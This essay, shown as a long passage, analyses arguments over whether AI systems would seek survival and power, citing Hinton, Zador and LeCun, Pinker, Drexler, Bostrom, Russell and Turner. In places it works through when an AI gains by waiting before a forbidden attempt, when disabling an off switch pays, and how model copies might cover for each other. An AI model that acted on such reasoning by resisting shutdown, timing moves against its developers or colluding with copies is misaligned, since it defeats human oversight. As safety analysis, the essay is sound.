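With batches of equal size and ordinary gradient descent, this is the same step that a single model would take after processing all n batches. The copies stay identical, and each benefits from data it never saw. For the trillion-weight model described earlier, one full exchange involves 16 trillion bits per copy, while a written sentence carries about a hundred. Hinton gives this as one reason chatbots have thousands of times more knowledge than any one person.

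Most models can use this method only during training. The copies also have to start from the same weights and average often. Copies that learned separately for a long time could develop conflicting habits, like those that spoiled some of Gilestro's merges. The method also needs digital precision and fast links between machines, so a developer who moved to mortal hardware to save energy would lose both pooling and immortality.

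### Whether copies would cooperate like clones

Model instances that share weights and pool their learning resemble a family of perfect clones, and clones in nature can be highly cooperative. The cells of a human body all descend from one fertilised egg, and most of them work and die without leaving descendants beyond that body. If instances of a model cooperated in this way, a developer could not safely use one to monitor another.

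The British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 when selection favours helping relatives. An inherited tendency to help spreads if

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is 1/2. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more, then rb is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and the tendency spreads. For clones r is 1, so any help that gains the recipient more than it costs the helper will do.

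It is tempting to set r = 1 for two copies of a model and conclude that they will help each other. But relatedness is not simply a measure of similarity. It compares the recipient with the rest of the population:

r = (f − f̄)/(1 − f̄)

Here f is the chance that the recipient carries the helper's variant, and f̄ is how common the variant is in the whole population. For clones in a mixed population, f = 1 and r = 1. If every member of the population is identical, f̄ is also 1, and the formula becomes 0/0. Selection needs variation to act on, so Hamilton's rule makes no prediction about a population made up only of one model's instances.

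The rule also describes a process that takes generations, so high relatedness without a history of selection is weak evidence of loyalty. The rule accounts for the behaviour of body cells because organisms whose cells cooperated left more offspring. Human identical twins also have an r of 1, which makes a twin as closely related to their sibling's children as to their own. Few twins treat both sets of children exactly alike, presumably because twins have always been too rare for selection to shape a special response to them.

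Such a history could begin for AI if two competing models differed in how well their instances work together, customers ran them in large teams, and developers built the next generation from whichever model's teams got more done. Selection would then favour the kind of cooperation among copies that customers notice and pay for, although a general habit of helping other copies might extend to covering up their mistakes.

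Copies might also cooperate for reasons other than kinship. If they all pursue the same outcome, each gains when another succeeds. And because they respond alike to the same situation, each can expect the other to make the same choice, which favours cooperation when fighting would harm both. However, cooperation here depends more on the copies' aims than on their similarity, and identical weights do not guarantee identical aims. Two instances negotiating for a buyer and a seller, for example, will compete if each tries to do its own task well.

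### Whether a system must be at risk to care

Some cognitive scientists doubt that a model could want to survive. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a machine would need a certain kind of body to want this. Di Paolo works in the enactive approach, which traces thought and perception to how living things maintain themselves. The approach grew out of work by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word autopoiesis for a system that produces its own parts, including the boundary between it and its surroundings.

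The simplest example is a cell, which Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 has two conflicting needs. It must be open to the world to take in the matter and energy it rebuilds itself from, but it must also close itself off to remain distinct from the world. The cell manages this by constantly adjusting what its membrane lets through, according to its own state and the conditions outside. If it gets this wrong, it falls apart. Things in its environment are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anyone else thinks of them, and on the enactive view all caring begins with this fact.

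Di Paolo imagines a robot that would meet the standard. Its skills fade unless it uses them, but using them makes it overheat, and it needs those skills to cool down and find energy. Such a robot could not be indifferent to what it did. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until the next day. A language model doesn't face this pressure, because its weights stay the same whether it answers well, badly or not at all.

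That last point holds for a finished model, but less clearly for one in training. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers determine how its weights change. But the weights do not decay if the model does nothing, and training software, not the model, makes the changes. Mortal computation, where knowledge is tied to a particular body and lost with it, might produce something closer to Di Paolo's robot.

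Hinton rejects the conclusion, telling Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. On Di Paolo's view, concern for survival cannot arise this way, because it has to be the core concern from which others grow. The two positions conflict less if caring about survival is distinguished from acting to survive. LeDoux's work suggests that even people can behave defensively without feeling fear. A program could likewise block its own shutdown even if it had nothing to lose. Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, and that would matter for whether a model can suffer a loss, but it would not show that the model is safe to switch off.

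### Selection without reproduction

Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, use computer simulations to challenge Godfrey-Smith's requirement that survivors pass on what distinguished them. That requirement might seem to exclude a model that cannot reproduce without human help from natural selection. They replace inheritance from parent to offspring with "memory", which they define as any process that keeps the mix of types in a population fairly stable over time.

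One simulated world contains two types of unit, A and B, which never reproduce. The environment produces both, somewhat as a rock pore on the sea floor might produce molecules. At regular intervals an extinction removes every unit, so none can pass anything on directly. But units can change their surroundings so that the environment later makes more of their type, and these changes outlast the extinction. Biologists call this niche construction, and their standard example is a beaver's dam.

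In the first runs, the environment at first produced B at twice the rate of A, but only A could alter the environment. With unlimited resources, A made up 83% of the population after just two extinctions. Papale and colleagues then made the production rates equal and let B units last 20 time steps and A units 10. When neither type could alter the environment, the longer-lived B dominated. When only A could, it took over quickly. When both could but A was twice as effective, the two types became about equally common, and A needed to be four times as effective to dominate. In the final runs, the environment at first produced A in only one of 100 linked compartments, and a few units drifted to neighbouring compartments at each extinction. A became the majority type after 20 extinctions and had almost completely replaced B after 35.

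Papale and colleagues expect the idea to apply to corporations and social institutions. They do not discuss AI, but the idea can be extended to it. When a company retires a generation of models, every public instance disappears, but customers still have the software they built around those models and the habits they formed while using them. Text the models wrote may end up in later training data. If these effects lead developers to make the next model similar, a type of model can persist and spread even though no model copied itself.

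The simulations show that such a process is possible in principle. Because they introduced no new variants, they show only how the mix of existing types can change, not how new abilities or drives would arise. Some biologists may also prefer to keep the word "selection" for cases with parents and offspring. The result on lifespan is the most useful for the comparison with AI. Lasting longer helped B, but A's influence on what came next could outweigh that advantage. Similarly, a model that stayed on its servers for years might affect the future less than one that its makers withdrew on schedule and then imitated.

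### Whether immortality makes an AI patient

An AI that wanted to take control might do best to behave well for years and wait for a good opportunity, since an immortal machine apparently would not run out of time as human plotters do. Hinton said in the Bristol lecture that immortality may give AI systems "a different outlook on life".

Medawar's test tubes show that something that never ages can still be at risk. The tubes do not age, yet only 28% of them survive a year. The corresponding danger for a model is that its developer will replace it. Anthropic's promise not to retire Fable 5.2 covers only the model's first year.

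Suppose an AI system can make one attempt at something its developers would forbid. The attempt has a 20% chance of success now or a 60% chance in a year, when the system will have more access. If the risk of being replaced during the year is 50%, waiting gives a 30% chance overall (0.5 × 60%), which is better than acting now. If the risk is 70%, waiting gives only 18%, which is worse. With q for the risk of replacement, and p₀ and p₁ for the chances now and later, waiting is better when

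(1 − q)p₁ > p₀

In this example, the two choices are equally good when q is two-thirds. Longer waits are much harder to justify. At a 50% yearly risk, the system has only a 3% chance of still being in use after five years, so even guaranteed success then would be worth less than the 20% chance now.

The calculation changes if replacement does not end the system's project. Suppose the yearly risk of replacement is 70%, but there is an even chance that the successor will have the same goal and the same opportunity. The chance of success after waiting rises from 18% to 39%, and waiting is again the better choice. For a system that cares about an outcome and not about itself, it matters more that the goal survives than that the weights do. Stored weights help only if someone is likely to run them again.

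Immortality could also make a system take more risks. A person who attempts a coup may die for it, while a model with a safe backup may lose little by failing. Whether a backup encourages waiting or risk-taking depends on how the developers would respond to a failed attempt, and they might well delete or retrain the model.

Flies that faced heavy random mortality evolved to breed early, so selection matched the timing of their reproduction to the danger. Selection has not matched a model's timing to its risk of replacement in this way. A model would have to estimate that risk or pick up a tendency from training, and it could get the timing wrong. If it reasoned well, frequent replacement would push it to act sooner, for example at a 20% chance of success instead of waiting for 60%. Developers would then face weaker attempts but have less time to prepare for the first one.

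## The view that AI has no drive to dominate because it did not evolve

An AI system only has to choose between acting now and waiting if it wants control. Some scientists see no reason to expect it to. They argue that humans want status and power because those desires helped their ancestors reproduce, and that AI systems have no such ancestors.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari draws the opposite lesson from evolution. According to Quanta Magazine, he told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that four billion years of evolution had shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie, and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. People who think AI has no drive to dominate deny that intelligence alone would give it a will to survive.

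### Zador and LeCun's argument

The best-known statement of the view is Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun published in 2019. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks with Hinton, who now takes the opposite view. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means, not the goal.
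2. Organisms pursue survival and reproduction because natural selection built these goals into their nervous systems as instincts.
3. Among the primates from which humans descend, intelligence helped individuals become dominant, and dominance helped them reproduce. Humans therefore tend to assume that intelligence and the wish to dominate go together.
4. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
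5. An AI system can therefore be intelligent without wanting to survive or dominate, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

Zador and LeCun conclude that AI is unlikely to seize power of its own accord. They do expect people to use it in weapons, and they think it may put many people out of work.

Their evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

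The elephants are the better evidence. Males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence cannot explain why the males fight for dominance and the females mostly do not. This supports the first premise, but it doesn't show that hormones are the only possible source of such behaviour, especially in machines, which have no hormones.

LeCun repeated the argument to TIME in 2024, adding that the smartest people rarely want to be anyone's boss. The interviewer replied that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun answered that evolution gave humans this urge because they are a social species with hierarchies, whereas orangutans have no use for it. The interviewer said that this was why humans, not orangutans, were the dominant species.

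The interviewer had a point, because even if most intelligent agents have no interest in power, the few that do may acquire most of it. To rule out takeover, LeCun's argument would have to apply to nearly every capable AI system, not just the typical one.

### Pinker's version

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case a year earlier, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. Pinker compares the fear of AI takeover to a worry that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize cattle. Eagles hunt because they are hungry, and engineers can build a plane without making it hungry. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker writes. He argues that the two go together in humans because natural selection is competitive. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to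 barbecue themselves for people to eat.

The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes the claim that predictions of AI doom project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In another passage, quoted in Boudry's essay for Human Progress, Pinker says that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without becoming ruthless conquerors. Boudry adds in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let others rewrite their goals. Pinker's example therefore shows that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but not that it can exist without a drive for self-preservation, and an AI system that resisted only shutdown and retraining could still be dangerous.

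Karmatics' *Beyond Our Baggage* points out that a worker honeybee dies when it stings a threat to the hive, although many simpler animals protect themselves. Workers are infertile, and their genes spread through the queen's offspring, so selection favoured workers that would die for the colony. The essay calls human survival instincts "evolutionary baggage" and expects AI to be more like the bee. This is only partly reassuring, because the bee gives up its life to attack. An AI system that cared nothing for itself could also do great harm in defence of something else.

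Pinker also dismisses the fear that an AI system would follow an instruction too literally, for example by flooding a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. Pinker argues that a machine clever enough to be that dangerous would understand what people meant. This argument fits badly with the claim that being smart is different from wanting something. A system could know that people wanted the town to stay dry and still have no motive to keep it dry. Pinker's argument that people would test such a machine before giving it control is stronger.

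Some of Pinker's reassurance is also out of date. In 2018 he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. By January 2024, according to TIME, Mark Zuckerberg had made building it one of Meta's central goals.

### What selection acts on in machine learning

Zador and LeCun's fourth premise, that AI systems did not go through natural selection, can be challenged. The writer Robert Wright told Executive Functions that training is "a lot like" natural selection, and he argues that training a language model is at least as much a process of natural selection as of learning, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*. Gradient descent does not meet Lewontin's conditions, but it resembles selection closely enough that anyone who thinks AI lacks human drives has to explain what training favours instead.

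Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025, revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* in January 2026) that selection in biology acts on whole organisms, which either survive to reproduce or do not. Every living animal comes from an unbroken line of DNA copying that goes back billions of years. Self-preservation was a precondition for everything else that evolved, including intelligence.

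In machine learning, selection acts on the parts of a system and on the methods that produce it. Training software adjusts the weights to reduce errors on a task. Researchers choose architectures that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably give useful results, and data that leads to the behaviour they want. None of these choices is meant to help a system survive.

Failure also affects evolution and training differently. If an organism dies before reproducing, its genes are not passed on, whereas training software uses the errors from a poor set of weights to calculate how to adjust those weights.

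Drexler goes on to list features that organisms must have and AI systems can do without:

| Feature | Why organisms need it | Why AI systems can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | A species persists only by reproducing | People can build and copy the system |
| Self-modification | Organisms must grow, heal and learn | People can update the system from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | People can start the system whenever they need it |
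| Acting on the world | Organisms must act to survive | The system persists without acting, and can respond without initiating anything |
| Goals as an organising principle | All of an organism's abilities serve fitness | Goal-directed behaviour is one learned pattern among others |

The features in the table are optional for AI. Developers can give a system a long memory, let it start tasks unprompted or allow it to change its own code, and customers may pay them to do so.

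Drexler thinks people overlook these differences because they see AI through a "creature frame". They expect any intelligent system to be a single agent that pursues its own goals, preserves itself and resists constraints. In Drexler's alternative, the "resource frame", AI is a pool of abilities that people can shape, combine and direct. People using this frame ask what to build and how to organise it, rather than what "the AI" will want.

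Many current products fit the resource frame quite well. One application may call on dozens of models, each of which runs only for a brief task, so it is hard to say which entity would be trying to survive. When instances pool what they learn, knowledge accumulates even though no individual instance lasts.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave Quanta Magazine an example of how people think of some AI systems as creatures but not others. Nobody worries that the video generator Sora will try to avoid shutdown or gather resources so that it can finish a video. She thinks this is because Sora does not communicate with people in language.

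Drexler is right that survival is not the target of training, but training could still reward it indirectly. If a model learns long tasks by reinforcement learning and earns nothing when its run ends before the task is complete, training might strengthen habits that keep the run going. Drexler says that a system trained to win a game is not trained to want to play often, or at all. That is a good reason to doubt that the model would want to exist between tasks, but it doesn't rule out resistance to interruption during one.

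### Two meanings of "goal"

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry attributes part of the disagreement to ambiguity in the word "goal", which people use for both the drives of animals and the targets of programs. An animal's drives are non-negotiable, hold in every context, and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive. The targets of programs are narrow, short-sighted and dependent on context, and they involve no self.

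Boudry's example in Human Progress is a chess engine. Saying that the engine "wants" to win helps to predict its moves. But the goal is limited to one game, or even one move, and no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate. Boudry argues that developers should limit the goals of future systems in a similar way, so that a system pursues a target only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. They could also add a rule that reduces the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown at all.

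The chess engine is weaker evidence than it seems, because it can only make chess moves. It has no move that would stop someone from unplugging its computer, and no information about that possibility. On the board, an engine that learns only from wins and losses still comes to guard its king and value extra pieces, because both help it win. An AI agent that can run commands on its own computer has many more options. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, survival and resources would help such an agent achieve almost any goal.

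Developers could easily add Boudry's rule about shutdown to a program whose goals they write out. They don't specify a neural network's goals this way, so they would have to train the model to follow the rule and then test whether it does.

Goals can also fall between Boudry's two kinds. One reader of *What Does AI Want?* replied that AI agents already pursue goals over longer and longer periods, and predicted that agents with fairly coherent identities and lasting goals would arrive soon. An agent that works for several days, keeps notes and resumes after interruptions still has a goal that someone gave it, but that goal is not short-sighted in the way a chess engine's is.

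Boudry makes a similar distinction about deception. A moth does not understand its deceptive wing markings, but the genes for them leave more copies when the markings fool predators. A language model in use gains no such benefit from what it says, so Boudry holds that its falsehoods only look like deception.

The difference from evolution is less clear during reinforcement learning. A false answer does not leave copies of itself as a gene does, but if the scorer marks it as correct, training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

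### Whether the conclusion follows

In its simplest form, the argument is that evolution gave humans a drive to dominate, and AI lacks this drive because it did not evolve. By the same reasoning, AI would have no intelligence, since human intelligence also came from evolution. In Pinker's example, jet planes fly without having evolved because engineers found another way to produce flight. A drive for power could also have more than one cause.

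Suppose that a competitive evolutionary history gives an agent such a drive with probability 0.9, and that all other causes together do so, independently, with probability 0.2. The probability for an evolved agent is

1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.2) = 0.92

Suppose the probability that an AI system has a drive to dominate falls to 0.2 without an evolutionary history. Zador and LeCun's argument could then be right about evolution and still leave a substantial risk. Their premises do not establish how large the remaining probability is, which depends on how developers train AI systems and what they train them to do.

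A defender can reply that engineers made AI intelligent on purpose, whereas nobody is trying to make it want power. LeCun told TIME that "we set their goals", referring to AI systems, and that nobody would buy an AI built to dominate. Futurism quotes his prediction that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun compares future scientists to professors who direct very able doctoral students, and says that even if AI systems are better at research, "we will still be their boss".

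This reply is reasonable, but it depends on good engineering, not on the absence of evolution. An AI system that never evolved a drive to dominate also lacks an evolved drive to obey and the inherited sympathy and social inhibitions that restrain most people. According to The Decoder, LeCun wants to give future systems hard-coded guardrails that would work as those inhibitions do in humans. Developers would have to succeed in building what evolution gave humans.

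Stuart Russell raised a related objection soon after the 2019 article appeared, in an exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He insisted that the worry had never depended on anyone giving machines emotions of survival or power. LeCun replied that safeguards could easily prevent the behaviour Russell feared, and compared an AI without them to a car without brakes, which nobody would be stupid enough to build. LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, which was a fair description in 2019 but does not fit today's agents.

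One species can also badly harm another without wanting to dominate it. People have destroyed much of the orangutans' forest for timber and farmland. Even if AI has no drive to dominate, an AI system could still cause harm while pursuing something else.

Drexler's revised essay, *The Resource Frame*, makes a narrower claim than its original title suggests. Drexler accepts that AI systems already behave in goal-directed ways, that instrumental convergence arguments are correct when their conditions hold, and that capable systems are not automatically safe. He claims only that current methods do not by default produce survival drives that underlie everything a system does.

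Drexler uses the term "contingent agency" for goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that arises from particular conditions. Its possible sources include reinforcement learning, imitation of human text, designs that maintain a goal over time, and companies that use AI to maximise profit. Drexler expects these risks to be easier for developers and governments to correct than a drive on which the whole system was built.

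Drexler also argues that the two sides have unequal burdens of proof. People who see AI as a creature must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerously autonomous, while Drexler needs only one workable design that does not. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks safe advanced AI is impossible, but a weaker one to people who worry about what companies will build, because companies might not choose a safe design even if one exists.

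### Systems selected to please people

Drexler expects selection to produce a different danger. Developers keep the changes that make a system more useful or appealing, so over time systems become very good at giving people what they appear to want, which may not be good for those people. Drexler worries that this could damage people's judgement, abilities, values and control over their own lives.

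Drexler's example is social media, where he says software that selects posts for engagement has produced addiction and polarisation. The software had no goals of its own and did what its makers had selected it to do.

LeCun and Russell disagreed about this case in their 2019 exchange. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He took this as evidence that people can correct a bad objective. Russell replied that Facebook had nevertheless put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The episode supports both of them, because Facebook corrected the objective, but only after the system had been running at a very large scale. People might take longer to notice a similar mistake in an AI assistant selected for approval, because its users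 would be satisfied.

As a safeguard, Drexler proposes dividing large projects into stages, the way human organisations do. Some models draft alternative plans and others evaluate them. People then choose a plan or ask for changes. Further models carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, while others monitor the results. He says this would reduce the risks but not eliminate them.

The arrangement relies on the judgement of the people who choose between plans, and systems selected to please them would tend to weaken that judgement. If developers reward planning models for plans that people approve, the models may learn to make plans attractive and their flaws hard to see. The models that evaluate the plans could expose those flaws, but only if developers reward them for something other than the same people's approval.

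## The view that having goals is enough to make an AI seek survival and power

Many AI safety researchers accept that AI has no inherited drive to survive but still expect it to resist shutdown. They argue that a system has a reason to stay on if it cannot reach its goal once it is off. Money, computing power and influence also help with most goals. On this view, survival and power are instrumental goals, meaning that an agent pursues them to achieve its final goals, which it wants for their own sake.

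### Omohundro and Bostrom

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a robot whose only goal is to play good chess will try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, also predicts that the robot will break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, whatever methods its makers used to build it. *The basic AI drives* (2008), the paper behind the lecture, calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to prevent them.

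The prediction depends on the robot pursuing its goal consistently. Omohundro expects it to do so because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip and never being better off. He expects an AI system that could rewrite itself to look for such weaknesses and remove them, until it always chose the option with the highest expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

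In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker makes much the same point when he says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals, including survival and getting resources, are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

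Bostrom also agrees with Zador and LeCun about evolution. An intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring because it had evolved, while an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. People file their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost everything else they want, not because they feel an urge to file them.

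Bostrom's thesis has limits that later summaries often omit. Survival is useful to an agent only if its goal extends into the future. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy and much more reason to keep its final goals unchanged. Acquiring resources makes sense only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. But when there are no drawbacks, even a modest goal can justify acquiring more. An agent that had to make 32 paperclips could keep using new resources to check that it had made 32.

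In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom claimed that existential catastrophe is "the default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine (quoted in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*). This is much stronger than the claim that agents would prefer not to be shut down, because it requires them to seek enough power to displace humanity.

### When preventing shutdown is worthwhile

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) quotes Stuart Russell's summary of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Whether a robot should therefore protect itself depends on what it would gain and lose by doing so.

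Suppose an agent scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it does not, and there is a 30% chance that someone will shut it down first. The agent can prevent this, for example by disabling the off switch, but doing so lowers its score by 0.05. Its expected score is 0.95 if it disables the switch and 0.70 if it leaves the switch alone, since it then finishes only 70% of the time. An agent that cares only about the task will disable the switch, even though survival is not part of its goal.

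Small changes to the example reverse the answer:

| Situation | Prevent shutdown | Allow shutdown | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.95 | 0.70 | Prevent |
| The agent values shutdown as highly as success | 0.95 | 1.00 | Allow |
| The task ends before anyone can shut the agent down | 0.95 | 1.00 | Allow |
| People detect 30% of attempts and shut the agent down | 0.65 | 0.70 | Allow |

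If p is the chance of shutdown, s is the value the agent places on being shut down, and c is the cost of a method that always works, preventing shutdown is better when

p(1 − s) > c

With p = 0.3 and c = 0.05, this holds only if s is below about 0.83. The agent can therefore value shutdown somewhat less than success and still leave the switch alone. Developers also have to avoid setting s too high, because an agent that valued shutdown above success would try to get itself switched off.

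### The 2019 exchange

Russell, LeCun and Zador argued over versions of this calculation in the online exchange that followed *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Russell described a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell said that the robot's best strategy includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, and called this "a simple mathematical observation".

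Russell was right about that model, in which the robot faces no penalty for pressing the button that prevents shutdown (c = 0). Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown is then enough to justify pressing it. If the penalty were 0.05, the robot would ignore so small a risk.

LeCun first replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This argument works well for short errands, where the task ends before shutdown. It works less well for tasks with no natural end, such as keeping a company's website running.

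The safeguards LeCun had in mind were extra terms in the machine's objective, and designers could add more if the machine misbehaved. In the calculation, such terms would raise s or c. However, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that penalising power-seeking during training could backfire. Seeking power often produces results that earn rewards, so a system punished only when people notice may learn to seek power discreetly.

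Zador objected that attacking humans would be risky for an AI because they would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun expected a specialised defensive machine to beat a rogue one with similar computing power. If they are right, attempts to prevent shutdown will often fail, as in the last row of the table. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

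LeCun also argued that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would seek dominance. But by LeCun's own account orangutans have no use for dominance, so they would have no instrumental reason to seek it. Orangutans do protect their lives, but because they evolved, we cannot tell from them whether an instrumental reason alone would be enough to produce that behavior.

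Much of the disagreement came from answering different questions. Russell had shown what the best strategy is for a given goal and environment, while LeCun and Zador were predicting which goals and environments designers would choose. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that they also differed over acceptable risk, and that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not, given the stakes.

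Russell wanted designers to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* studies a robot that is unsure what the human wants and treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −1. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it leaves the switch working and the human stops the plan exactly when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, the expected value falls to 0.6 − e, so leaving the switch alone is still better when e is less than 0.4.

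The benefit disappears if the robot is certain that its plan is good. It then has nothing to learn from the human, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Russell's proposal therefore depends on keeping the robot uncertain when it should be, including when it is wrong.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The coffee robot is one example, but instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove a general version of that claim. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every state.

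In a simplified version of their example, an agent can enter either a room with two places to stay or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Suppose each of these three options has a random reward between 0 and 1. The shutdown state is worth 1/2 on average. In the room, the agent can choose the better of the two places, which is worth 2/3 on average. The room therefore gives the agent more power.

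The main theorems do not assume that rewards are random. Any three different rewards can be assigned to shutdown and the two places in the room in six ways. Shutdown receives the highest reward in two of these and a place in the room does in the other four, so an agent that cares about its long-run reward will enter the room in most cases. Turner and colleagues prove that most assignments of rewards favour one set of options over another whenever the first contains a copy of the second plus some extra options. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of lasting situations by staying alive and only one by dying immediately, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

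The theorems concern optimal strategies in small, fully specified worlds. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents following these strategies would gather resources at others' expense, and they note that designers try to choose good rewards rather than pick them at random. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results to many non-optimal decision procedures, provided that changing their targets can redirect them towards different outcomes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still leaves open whether today's leading models represent shutdown as an undesirable outcome, and it cites Turner's argument that trained systems do not aim at reward.

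The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems leave a large gap. They show that keeping options open is useful, but not that agents will pursue power, let alone pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. A forecast of catastrophe depends on agents being willing to sacrifice nearly everything else for power. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but even the certainty of getting away with it would not lead Thorstad to rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

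Thorstad also finds a problem with counting reward functions. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, Dreamland contains the highest reward in ten out of twelve cases, so most reward functions favour going there. Designers could easily solve the shutdown problem this way if real agents behaved as the count predicts. But if real agents would recognise Dreamland as shutdown with more states, the number of states doesn't reliably predict their behaviour.

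Thorstad's third objection is that even if most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power, training makes some goals far more likely than others. Similarly, most possible rankings of the ways to treat an old lady crossing the road put robbing or hurting her above helping her, since there are many more ways to harm her. That doesn't mean a decent person was lucky to want to help, because upbringing makes some values far more likely than others.

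This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as forecasts. Thorstad's reasons for optimism about training are weaker. One is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, said no when Thorstad asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. Answering a hypothetical question correctly is easier than behaving well throughout a long task, especially when the harmful step is less obvious.

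Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcomes as its destruction would. Survival therefore rarely removes options and usually adds some, so it is useful to agents with almost any goal. Most other choices involve trade-offs. An agent that must choose between money and allies gives up some possibilities either way, and nobody who doesn't know what it wants can say which choice gives it more power. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it achieve almost any goal.

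### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

Russell's gorilla problem is that humans could come to depend on the goodwill of more intelligent machines, as gorillas now depend on humans. The AI researcher Richard Ngo developed a similar comparison in 2020 under the name "the second species argument". It runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
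2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Despite the word "species", none of these steps involves evolution or common ancestry. Aliens with far better technology who wanted the Earth's minerals would be dangerous for the same reasons, even though they shared no ancestor with humans. Chimpanzees are among humans' closest relatives and fight over status, but they don't threaten humanity because they lack the power.

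The gap in power also matters more than the gap in intelligence. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla, but humans came to control gorillas' future through tools, farming and large-scale cooperation. An AI system would likewise need ways to affect the world, such as money, machines or people willing to follow its instructions.

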